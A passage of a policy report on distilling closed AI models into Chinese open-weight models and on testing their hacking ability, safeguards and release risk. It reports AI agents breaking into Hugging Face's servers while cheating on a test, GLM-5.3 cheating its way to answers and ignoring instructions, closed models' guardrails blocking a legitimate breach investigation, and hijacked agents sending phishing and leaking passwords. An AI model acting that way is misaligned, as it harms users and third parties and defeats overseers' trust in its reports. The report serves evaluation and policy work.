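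Early evidence suggested that students mostly picked up the teacher's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were close to ChatGPT's, much as Alpaca's testers had found, but the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. Developers copied short answers at that time, but they now copy long written-out reasoning and follow it with reinforcement learning, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to Kimi K3.

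In one of the cleanest recent comparisons, Lu and Liu pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, with and without a teacher's probabilities, keeping the data order and random seed the same. The best of the 24 teachers they tried improved the student's accuracy across 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3% in relative terms, which would take a model from 40% to just under 42%. That teacher was no larger than the student but had been trained on six times as much text. A teacher trained on the same amount of text as the best one, but with nearly five times as many weights as the student, gave an improvement of only 2.8%. Even a teacher that matched the student in size and training gave 1.5%, so some of the benefit of distillation does not depend on having a better teacher.

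Closed teachers can produce much larger gains on a narrow task. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Llama model on maths problems. On a set of grade-school problems, it scored 0.8% untuned, 3.4% after training on the final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on closed models' reasoning. On a harder set it scored 1%, 11%, and 12% to 16%, so the reasoning added at most five points more than the answers alone. The untuned model's near-zero score suggests that it had not yet learned to set out an answer, in which case learning the format accounts for part of the fifty-point jump on the grade-school set.

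None of these students was then trained with reinforcement learning, as a commercial model would be. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with copying a teacher's text, using the same maths questions for both and open models as teachers. Reinforcement learning alone beat copying alone in every case but one. Copying followed by reinforcement learning beat both, though the researchers had the resources to test the combination only on models of up to three billion weights. Copying also increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, which fits the idea that a teacher's text prepares the student for reinforcement learning.

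Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, got a different result with a larger student, Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They prepared it in three ways, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with a related model that also handles images. The scores are averages over eight text benchmarks and twenty image-and-text benchmarks.

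| Preparation | Text: before | Text: after | Images and text: before | Images and text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Copying the teacher's answers | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

The text student that copied its teacher's answers scored more than four points below the one with no teacher. Matching the teacher's probabilities added seven points, but in that version the student wrote the text and the teacher gave its probabilities for every token. When Dong and colleagues applied the teacher's probabilities to text the teacher had written, the image model scored 59.2 or 61.9, depending on the formula, compared with 61.7 with no teacher. Most of the advantage therefore came from a procedure that a customer of a closed model cannot carry out.

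The two experiments may disagree because their students started from different places. The small models in Javaheri and colleagues' combined runs had little reasoning ability, and copying gave them some. Qwen3-8B could already reason, and copying seems to have narrowed the range of continuations it would try, leaving reinforcement learning less to select from. The amount of copying matters too. When *SPEAR* (2026) varied the share of a maths data set that a four-billion-weight student used for copying, with reinforcement learning on the remainder, the final score was highest at 30% and then declined. (The decline has a second possible cause, since every problem used for copying was one fewer for reinforcement learning.)

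If this explanation is right, Claude's text should help a strong developer most in fields where the developer's own model is still weak. Lambert expects the same, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. But K3 is 350 times the size of the largest student model in any of these experiments, and nobody has shown that the results hold at that scale.

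### Estimates for the Chinese laboratories

The American security agencies give the highest assessment of the closed models' contribution. Their September advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. The White House memo of April had been more dismissive of the results, saying that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026), though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (ASIS International).

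Both statements could be true, since a company can depend heavily on a teacher and still end up behind it. But the memo's comparison does little to measure the teacher's contribution. If a student scores 60 and its teacher 80, the gap is 20 points whether the student would have scored 20 or 59 on its own. Students can also overtake their teachers. Lebovic (2026) replied to the memo the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet once moved ahead of the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

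Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much computing power distillation saves a developer that has a tenth as much as its rivals. Its rough guess is a several-fold saving, which is probably not enough to close the gap. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the apparent saving in pretraining was several-fold on a set of hard science questions and more than a hundredfold on a set of maths problems, so the estimate depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 used a sixth as many tokens as comparable models, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, and Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving.

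CNAS infers the value of distillation from the companies' behaviour, because they would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not benefit them. That shows distillation is worth the money to them, but not that their models depend on it. Beren says that developers copy from models because this is vastly cheaper than paying human experts to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the work. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would set some laboratories back temporarily, especially the independent ones. The reported delay at Z.ai fits that prediction, but the report comes from one anonymous source.

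A supporter of sanctions conceded in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The September advisory asserted that it was central, but press accounts of the advisory mention no supporting measurement. On the public evidence, Claude probably saved Moonshot time and money and may have improved Kimi noticeably at some tasks, but there is much less evidence that most of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

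### The comparison that would isolate the contribution

To measure how much Claude's outputs contributed to K3, someone would have to train the same base model with and without them, keep everything else the same, and compare the finished models. CNAS points out that outsiders don't have the base model, the distilled text, or the rest of the training data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

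The choice of what replaces Claude in the second run also matters. Without Claude, Moonshot would almost certainly have used a substitute, such as hired experts or the outputs of an open model. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller model than one would expect. A third run, using text from an open teacher, would measure what Claude added beyond the nearest substitute. That number would be the most useful to a regulator, because the substitute would still be available if access to Claude were cut off.

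A regulator with the power to demand records could use a test that needs less computing power: ask Moonshot for the copies of the model that it saved just before and just after training on Claude's outputs, and compare them. Dong and colleagues' results show how misleading that comparison could be. Training their text student to match the teacher's probabilities raised its score by only half a point at first, but by seven points after reinforcement learning. Training it to copy the teacher's answers raised its score by more than a point at first, but left it four points lower after reinforcement learning. Both saved copies would therefore have to go through the same reinforcement learning before anyone compared them, and that stage of fine-tuning needs the most computing power.

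## Testing whether the derived model is dangerous

Anyone can download K3's weights and test what the model can do without knowing where its abilities came from. But the case against models like K3 concerns their origin as well as their abilities. Critics argue that the student model acquires the closed model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and that open weights let users remove any safeguards the student does have.

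The last part is the least disputed, because fine-tuning can weaken the refusals of any open-weight model, derived or not. In February, Anthropic reported no tests of the other two parts. It wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and, two sentences later, made the weaker claim that they are "unlikely to retain" them.

### What training data can carry

A student can learn to refuse requests by training on its teacher's refusals, but it cannot inherit the teacher's filters or monitoring, which run on the provider's servers and never appear in the outputs. If the collected data include a request for help with a weapon, followed by Claude's refusal, training on the pair makes the student more likely to refuse similar requests. What the student inherits therefore depends on what its developer asked and which answers it kept. The campaigns that Anthropic described mostly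 targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and requests about these are seldom refused. A developer who did receive a refusal would have little reason to keep it, because it would not teach the student those skills.

Training data can also carry traits that no reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on those lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated this with a teacher trained to misbehave, and deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its student gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

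The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Two copies of one model respond in the same way to a small change in their weights, so a training step that brings the student's number lists closer to the teacher's also makes the student more like the teacher in other respects. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba train their own base models, so training on Claude's coding examples should not give those models Claude's good behaviour or any hidden fault. The risk is greater when someone fine-tunes one Qwen model on the outputs of another and assumes that filtering the text has made it safe.

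### Tests of dangerous abilities

Most government testing of Chinese open models for dangerous abilities has been about hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this testing, and they examined Moonshot's K3 together in July 2026, before the company published the weights.

One of the tests UK AISI and CAISI ran, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for milestones ranging from reproducing a crash to making the target run any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 did not reach the top milestone on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models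 reached it on an average of 20.

The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, K3 to step 17 and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. They also noted that the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

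Distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One possible mechanism is the filters that American providers run on their public services. Because of them, a developer collecting Claude's outputs might get a lot of ordinary programming and little hacking. The filters would then limit what the student model learned, even though it could not inherit them. No published experiment tests this, and general programming skill is itself a large part of hacking.

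K3's results were reassuring only briefly. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network.

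GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is also stronger than its predecessor. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

These results are good evidence that recent open models have dangerous hacking skills, but they do not show that the skills came from Claude. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without the teacher's outputs, as described earlier, on a test like ExploitBench.

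CAISI also left each model's trained refusals in place, so its scores may understate what a determined group could do with the weights. OpenAI tried to measure that worst case before it released gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 and other open models. The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open models.

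OpenAI was judging its own release against its own threshold, but the test design is right for open weights because it measures the model a hostile user could make. The result does not apply to K3 or GLM-5.3, which are much more capable than gpt-oss. Chinese developers seem not to have published anything comparable for biology. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report, found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing for biological risks.

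### Tests of safeguards

In the summary of *Red Lines*, Remler writes that agents built on DeepSeek's models are "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The original test did not measure how willing the models are to help a criminal, though a reader could easily take the figure that way.

The figure comes from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. An agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by reading email and running programs. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model, dropped the user's task and followed the hidden instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails,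 ran malware and passed on passwords.

The user is the victim in that test, so the result matters most to a company deciding whether to build on DeepSeek. The announcement also gave the ratio without the two rates, and 1% against 12% would produce the same ratio as 8% against 96%. Remler describes the test more fully in the body of the report, but the summary, which came a year after R1-0528, applies the figure to DeepSeek agents in general.

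Another result from the same evaluation is closer to Anthropic's claim. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model past its refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Later Chinese models did better on some tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The best of 31 public hijacking attacks never succeeded. But the model never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording didn't suggest a crime. It complied with sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

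Anthropic's researchers were more critical of the next version. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 helps with exploits when asked in neutral terms is consistent with their results.

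None of these comparisons can show whether a student model learned its teacher's refusals. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters on, but CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no filter. That is a fair way to compare how easily someone could misuse each model. To find out which refusals the student learned from its teacher, a tester would have to turn off the teacher's filters too and compare only the refusals trained into each model.

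### Distillation or too little safety training

If a derived model helps with 90% of harmful requests and its teacher with 5%, distillation might be responsible. The developer might instead have done little safety training, in which case the model would have been just as permissive if the developer had paid human experts to write every example. The two causes are hard to separate because they probably occur together, since a company in a hurry to catch up has a motive both to copy a rival's outputs and to skimp on safety.

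Remler's figures favour the second explanation. On a benchmark of harmful biological questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% in one generation to 6% in a later one. ByteDance's fell from 96% to 7%, and MiniMax's from 34% to below 1%. Remler links these falls to the switch to models that reason at length before answering. MiniMax is among the companies accused of distilling Claude, but the two steepest falls were at Tencent and ByteDance, which are not among those that Anthropic or the US agencies named in September 2026. The lack of an accusation does not prove that their models are independent.

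Kimi K2 Thinking may be a counterexample. US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family, on the outputs of American models. Remler lists Kimi K2 Thinking among the models that now refuse harmful biological questions at high rates, and CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. If the agencies are right, a derived model can be both capable and fairly well guarded, at least until somebody modifies it.

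Answers to political questions show how much a developer can change a model's behaviour, whatever model it was derived from. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted how many of the Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. In English, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.9%, below the range for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (1.4% to 3.6%). R1-0528, released four months later, scored 15.9%. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably as training data. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to train its own model to behave in ways Anthropic had not chosen.

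Remler suspects that Chinese developers add refusals afterwards to match published tests, because refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks had shown that they had fallen. If so, the rates depend mainly on what each developer does near the end of training, and a model's ancestry is a poor predictor of its refusal rate.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A laboratory could settle much of this with a small open base model.

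1. Choose one set of prompts, mostly ordinary and some harmful, and prepare three sets of answers: a closed teacher's answers with its refusals kept, the same answers with the refusals taken out, and answers from people or an independent model, also without refusals.
2. Fine-tune two copies of the base model on each set, then give one copy of each pair the same safety training. This produces six models.
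3. Adjust the length of training until all six score about the same on ordinary tests of ability. Otherwise a weak model might look safe merely because it cannot answer.
4. Run all six on the same machines with no filters, and count how often each complies with a fresh set of harmful requests.

The table gives invented compliance rates for one possible outcome.

| Source of the training answers | No safety training | Same safety training |
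|---|---|---|
| Closed teacher, refusals kept | 40% | 10% |
| Closed teacher, refusals removed | 80% | 20% |
| Independent source, no refusals | 80% | 20% |

Here distillation does no damage. Once the refusals are gone, ordinary safety training works equally well whether or not the answers came from a closed teacher, and keeping the teacher's refusals even helps. If the student of the closed teacher still complied 60% of the time after safety training, while the independent model complied 20% of the time, distillation would have made the model harder to make safe. A regulator would then have grounds to treat descent from a closed model as itself a warning sign.

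A regulator could also compare existing derived open models with non-derived ones of equal ability. Models whose developers openly trained them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs would be a convenient derived group. Non-derived models are harder to find, since any model trained on recent web pages was trained on a good deal of AI-generated text. The regulator would also need each developer's safety training records, because differences in safety training could otherwise confound this comparison too.

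Either version needs more requests than testers often use. With 30 requests, a measured compliance rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between compliance rates of 20% and 30%, a tester needs about 290 requests for each model.

### How scores mislead

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers are in a model's training data, which makes the model look more able than it is. Derived models can also be contaminated through the teacher, because a developer can ask it to solve problems that resemble a public test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on both the public SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults, and PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

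| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 scores six points below GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points below it on PortBench, the private test. Z.ai had ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.8 also scores 26 points lower on PortBench than on the public test. The two tests must partly measure different skills.

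A model can also reach correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this in Irregular's tests. A tester who counts only final answers would miss the cheating and credit such a model with skill it may not have.

Weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best performance out of it, makes a dangerous model look safe. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Remler notes that models also score higher on identical hacking tasks when the software around them includes better tools. The token budget also limits performance. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro a million tokens (weighted by cost) for each hacking challenge, while K3 had 100 million for the simulated network.

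The number of attempts can also change the verdict. An attack that works 5% of the time usually fails in a single trial, but someone who tries it ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries it fifty times has a 92% chance. K3's single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

Tests of safeguards become less informative over time because developers train against known attacks. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when CAISI wrote new attacks for the upgraded model. Testers with little time should begin with attacks that work on the best-defended models. In a hijacking competition that CAISI helped to analyse, such attacks were particularly likely to work on less well-defended models too, while attacks developed on poorly defended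 models did not carry over to well-defended ones.

### A checklist for testers

Whatever the subject, the tester should run the downloaded weights on its own machines and first reproduce one of the developer's published scores, as CAISI does, to catch set-up mistakes. It should state which safeguards were on. It should also test a version that a trusted team has fine-tuned for the worst case, under secure conditions. For comparison, it should include an open model of similar ability that was not derived from a closed one.

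For hacking:

- Use private or very recent tasks, and include whole network attacks as well as single exploits.
- Add active defenders and alarms where possible.
- Allow many attempts and a large budget, and report both the success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success.
- Test refusals with neutrally worded tasks as well as openly criminal requests, since GLM-5.2 treated the two so differently.

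For biology:

- Compare the model with specialists on practical laboratory questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of one virology test, on which human experts averaged 22.6%.
- Have experts grade whether the answers are correct. CAISI's biology benchmark measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts as a failure of the safeguards even if it would help nobody.
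- Measure whether people perform better with the model than without it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for such studies.

For alignment, meaning whether the model does what its user and developer intend:

- Set long tasks with explicit limits and count how often the model breaks them. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, AsiaOne reported.
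- Read the records of successful runs for signs of cheating.
- Try to hijack the model with attacks developed specifically against it.
- If the student and its teacher share a base model, test the student for the teacher's known faults, even if the training data look harmless.

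## Weighing the added risk of free release against its benefits

Tests show what a model can do for someone who has it. To judge whether publishing the weights would do harm, a regulator also needs to know how many people would misuse them, what those people could do without them, and how much damage the misuse would cause. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and other tools.

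### A formula for the added harm

Sort the would-be attackers into kinds, such as novices, criminal groups and state-backed teams. For each kind $i$, let $N_i$ be the number who would try in a year, $\Delta p_i$ the change that the release makes to each one's chance of success, and $H_i$ the harm that a success does. The added harm per year is then

$$R = \sum_i N_i\,\Delta p_i\,H_i$$

If a release raised each of 50 gangs' chance of success from 10% to 15%, and each success cost the victims $2 million, the release would add 50 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $5 million, in expected losses. A release can also lower the gangs' chance of success, because defenders use the same models.

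In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) listed what an assessment must cover before anyone can put numbers on the added risk: the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily people could defend against that added risk, and the assumptions behind the assessment. They checked seven published studies of misuse against the list and found six incomplete. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a good deal in fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about software is now too old to rely on, and it depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers.

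The estimated added risk of releasing a model depends heavily on what it is compared with. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open models that people could already download. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk because models at least as strong were already available.

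That is a sensible test for one release, but if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can pass it while the total danger keeps rising. A regulator therefore needs to weigh the added risk against the benefits twice, once for the single release and once for a policy that lets every developer release models of that ability.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

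In the letter Nvidia published in July, the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Those versions include the thousands of copies that people have already modified to remove refusals.

After launch, a closed model's provider can still reduce the number of attackers and their chance of success by closing accounts and tightening filters. After an open release, only outside defenders can reduce the risk, for example by patching software or screening orders for dangerous materials.

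A developer can correct a decision to withhold a model by publishing it later, but it can't take back a model once it's published. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is thin, though people lose the model's benefits in the meantime.

Closed models carry risks too. The signatories point out that intruders can breach them and that they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a provider's safeguards work. If people can easily jailbreak a closed model, publishing an open one of the same ability adds less risk.

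### Attackers and defenders

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. One signatory, Hugging Face, had just defended itself against such an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers while trying to cheat on a test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face's staff first asked closed models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' guardrails blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The staff then turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and started reconstructing it with open models before the two companies were in touch.

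"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone’s permission," Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026).

The Hugging Face example shows only that defenders need a model that will examine hostile code. OpenAI already had a Trusted Access programme that lets vetted security teams use its models more fully, and it let Hugging Face join after the breach, according to TechRadar. If Hugging Face had already been a member, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But vetting favours organisations that the provider has heard of, so a school's only technician is unlikely to be admitted.

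In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls Delangue's case overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. One attack this summer was similar. PaperCut, which makes print-management software, announced two flaws on 27 August. Four days later, an attacker started working on them with hundreds of agents running on a DeepSeek model. GreyNoise, a security company that watched the campaign, counted 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. The attacker broke into 11 of them within 26 seconds.

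However, the attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395, and a web firewall defeated at least one attempt, so ordinary defences still helped. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that signed the industry letter, describes the model as a cheap open-weight one. But the case is weaker evidence against open weights than it looks, because GreyNoise does not say whether the attacker ran the model privately or paid for a service. If the service was DeepSeek's own, DeepSeek could have closed the account, and the attack did not depend on the weights being public.

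An experiment by Epoch AI comes closer to isolating what an open model adds. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users, and anyone can work out the flaw from it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 this public information and up to 48 hours for each version. For all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, the model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

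Ament and colleagues had first spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and a real attacker would have to pay part of that. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. They make no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall. Their work also helped defenders, because the attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after they reported it.

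Closed models can also turn software patches into exploits. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. But Anthropic chose who could use that model, while GLM-5.3 was available to everyone.

Mozilla nevertheless says in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", because AI can find the flaws in a program before attackers do. This seems plausible for a browser that its maker can update every week, but much less so for old equipment. The programmer jyn argues that finding and writing fixes now takes little work and that the hard part is installing them, since critical systems often need a physical visit or a carefully staged update.

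In his July reply for Anthropic, Amodei rejected the general claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as a counterexample. He worried that a capable model might quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme for COVID-19. He asked for testing to settle the question. The contrast with software is still strong, because Mozilla can send a correction to 200 million people within days, which no vaccine maker can match.

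### Leaks and unequal access

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied to Amodei that open models are the mildest of AI's serious risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff test a model nobody outside has seen. The Hugging Face break-in fits this prediction, since the attackers were a closed company's agents.

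He also argues that one employee could leak a closed model, since it is only a few terabytes of data. A leak could release the strongest model without warning, whereas an open model usually comes out months after a similar closed one has gone on sale, which gives the public some warning.

Suppose the chance of a leak is 5% a year. Under the formula, a leak would then have to do 20 times as much harm as an open release to be equally bad in expectation, because the release is certain. That is possible if the leaked model is far ahead of the released one. But a government doesn't have to choose between preventing leaks and withholding dangerous weights.

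Sanfilippo also says that developers test open models before releasing them, but the search of Chinese technical papers done for CNAS makes that doubtful for biology.

His argument about access is stronger. Volunteers maintain much of the software everyone depends on. Those outside the closed companies' security programmes will miss flaws they could otherwise find, while determined attackers will get good models anyway, for example by training an open one further. Restricting open weights would therefore weaken defence unless these volunteers were offered an alternative. That could be free access to closed models, but then a few American companies would decide who can use them for defence.

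### The cost of running a very large model

Nathan Lambert's reply to fears about hacking is that downloading a model is not the same as being able to run it. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April, he guessed that a model the size of Mythos would have about 8 trillion weights and need roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at some $10,000 a day. He concluded that such models would give the best attackers better tools but would not hand "a nuke to every teenager". (He also asked readers not to treat the estimate as a basis for policy.)

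An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them can hold exactly 8 trillion weights at one byte each. Operators can often store each weight in half a byte with a modest loss of quality. Lambert's price comes to $100 per chip per day. The table applies these figures to two Chinese models, K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 that has 320 billion weights according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

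| Model | Weights | Chips and daily cost at one byte per weight | Chips and daily cost at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert's guess for Mythos | 8 trillion | 100 chips, $10,000 | 50 chips, $5,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 35 chips, $3,500 | 18 chips, $1,800 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 4 chips, $400 | 2 chips, $200 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. Even so, the estimate is well above what K3 requires, and it hardly applies to GLM-5.3 Flash. At half a byte per weight, GLM-5.3 Flash takes up 160 gigabytes, which fits on an Apple desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory that costs about $9,500. The blogger jyn estimates that the equipment costs $5,000 to $15,000.

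Lambert's point survives in a weaker form, because cheap equipment is slow. By jyn's estimate the Apple machine would produce around 30 tokens a second. At that speed it would need more than five weeks to write 100 million tokens, the budget that AISI allows for one attempt at its simulated corporate network. (The real time would be shorter, since much of the budget is text the model reads, which goes faster.)

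Few attackers need to own the hardware, though, because they can rent a model by the token. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run with that budget cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hosting company could in principle notice and stop them, but Ament and colleagues, who described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise, triggered no safeguards at any provider they used, including Z.ai.

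State-backed attackers could easily afford this, as even $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, but a state that employs skilled hackers may gain little from the model. Cost keeps casual attackers from running the largest models privately, but not criminal groups, whose abilities may change the most.

### How much time the lag gives defenders

Open models trail closed ones, and advocates of open release say this gives defenders time. Lambert called the delay "a total blessing". In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the writer Scott Alexander puts the closed models' lead at about six months. He thinks that is long enough to warn people and prepare, if the closed models are on our side.

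The latest estimate of the gap is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index of ability and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

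General ability may not be the right measure of how far open models lag. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on hacking alone and found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. K3.1 Pro has since narrowed that gap. AISI found it about level with Claude Mythos 5, which was about five months old when K3.1 Pro's weights were released. Public benchmarks can also make the lag look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* estimates it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

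Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and laboratories may have had the same abilities earlier. The time between a laboratory first seeing a dangerous skill and everyone having it may therefore be longer than the 64 days between the two releases. The extra time protects people only if the laboratory tells somebody about the skill.

Whether a lead of two months or six is enough depends on what defenders have to do. It may give them time to use a closed model to find and fix old flaws in a browser. It helps much less against attacks like the one on Firefox, because each fix starts a new race between attackers and defenders after the open model is out. In biology, a lead of a few months is too short, because defences take years.

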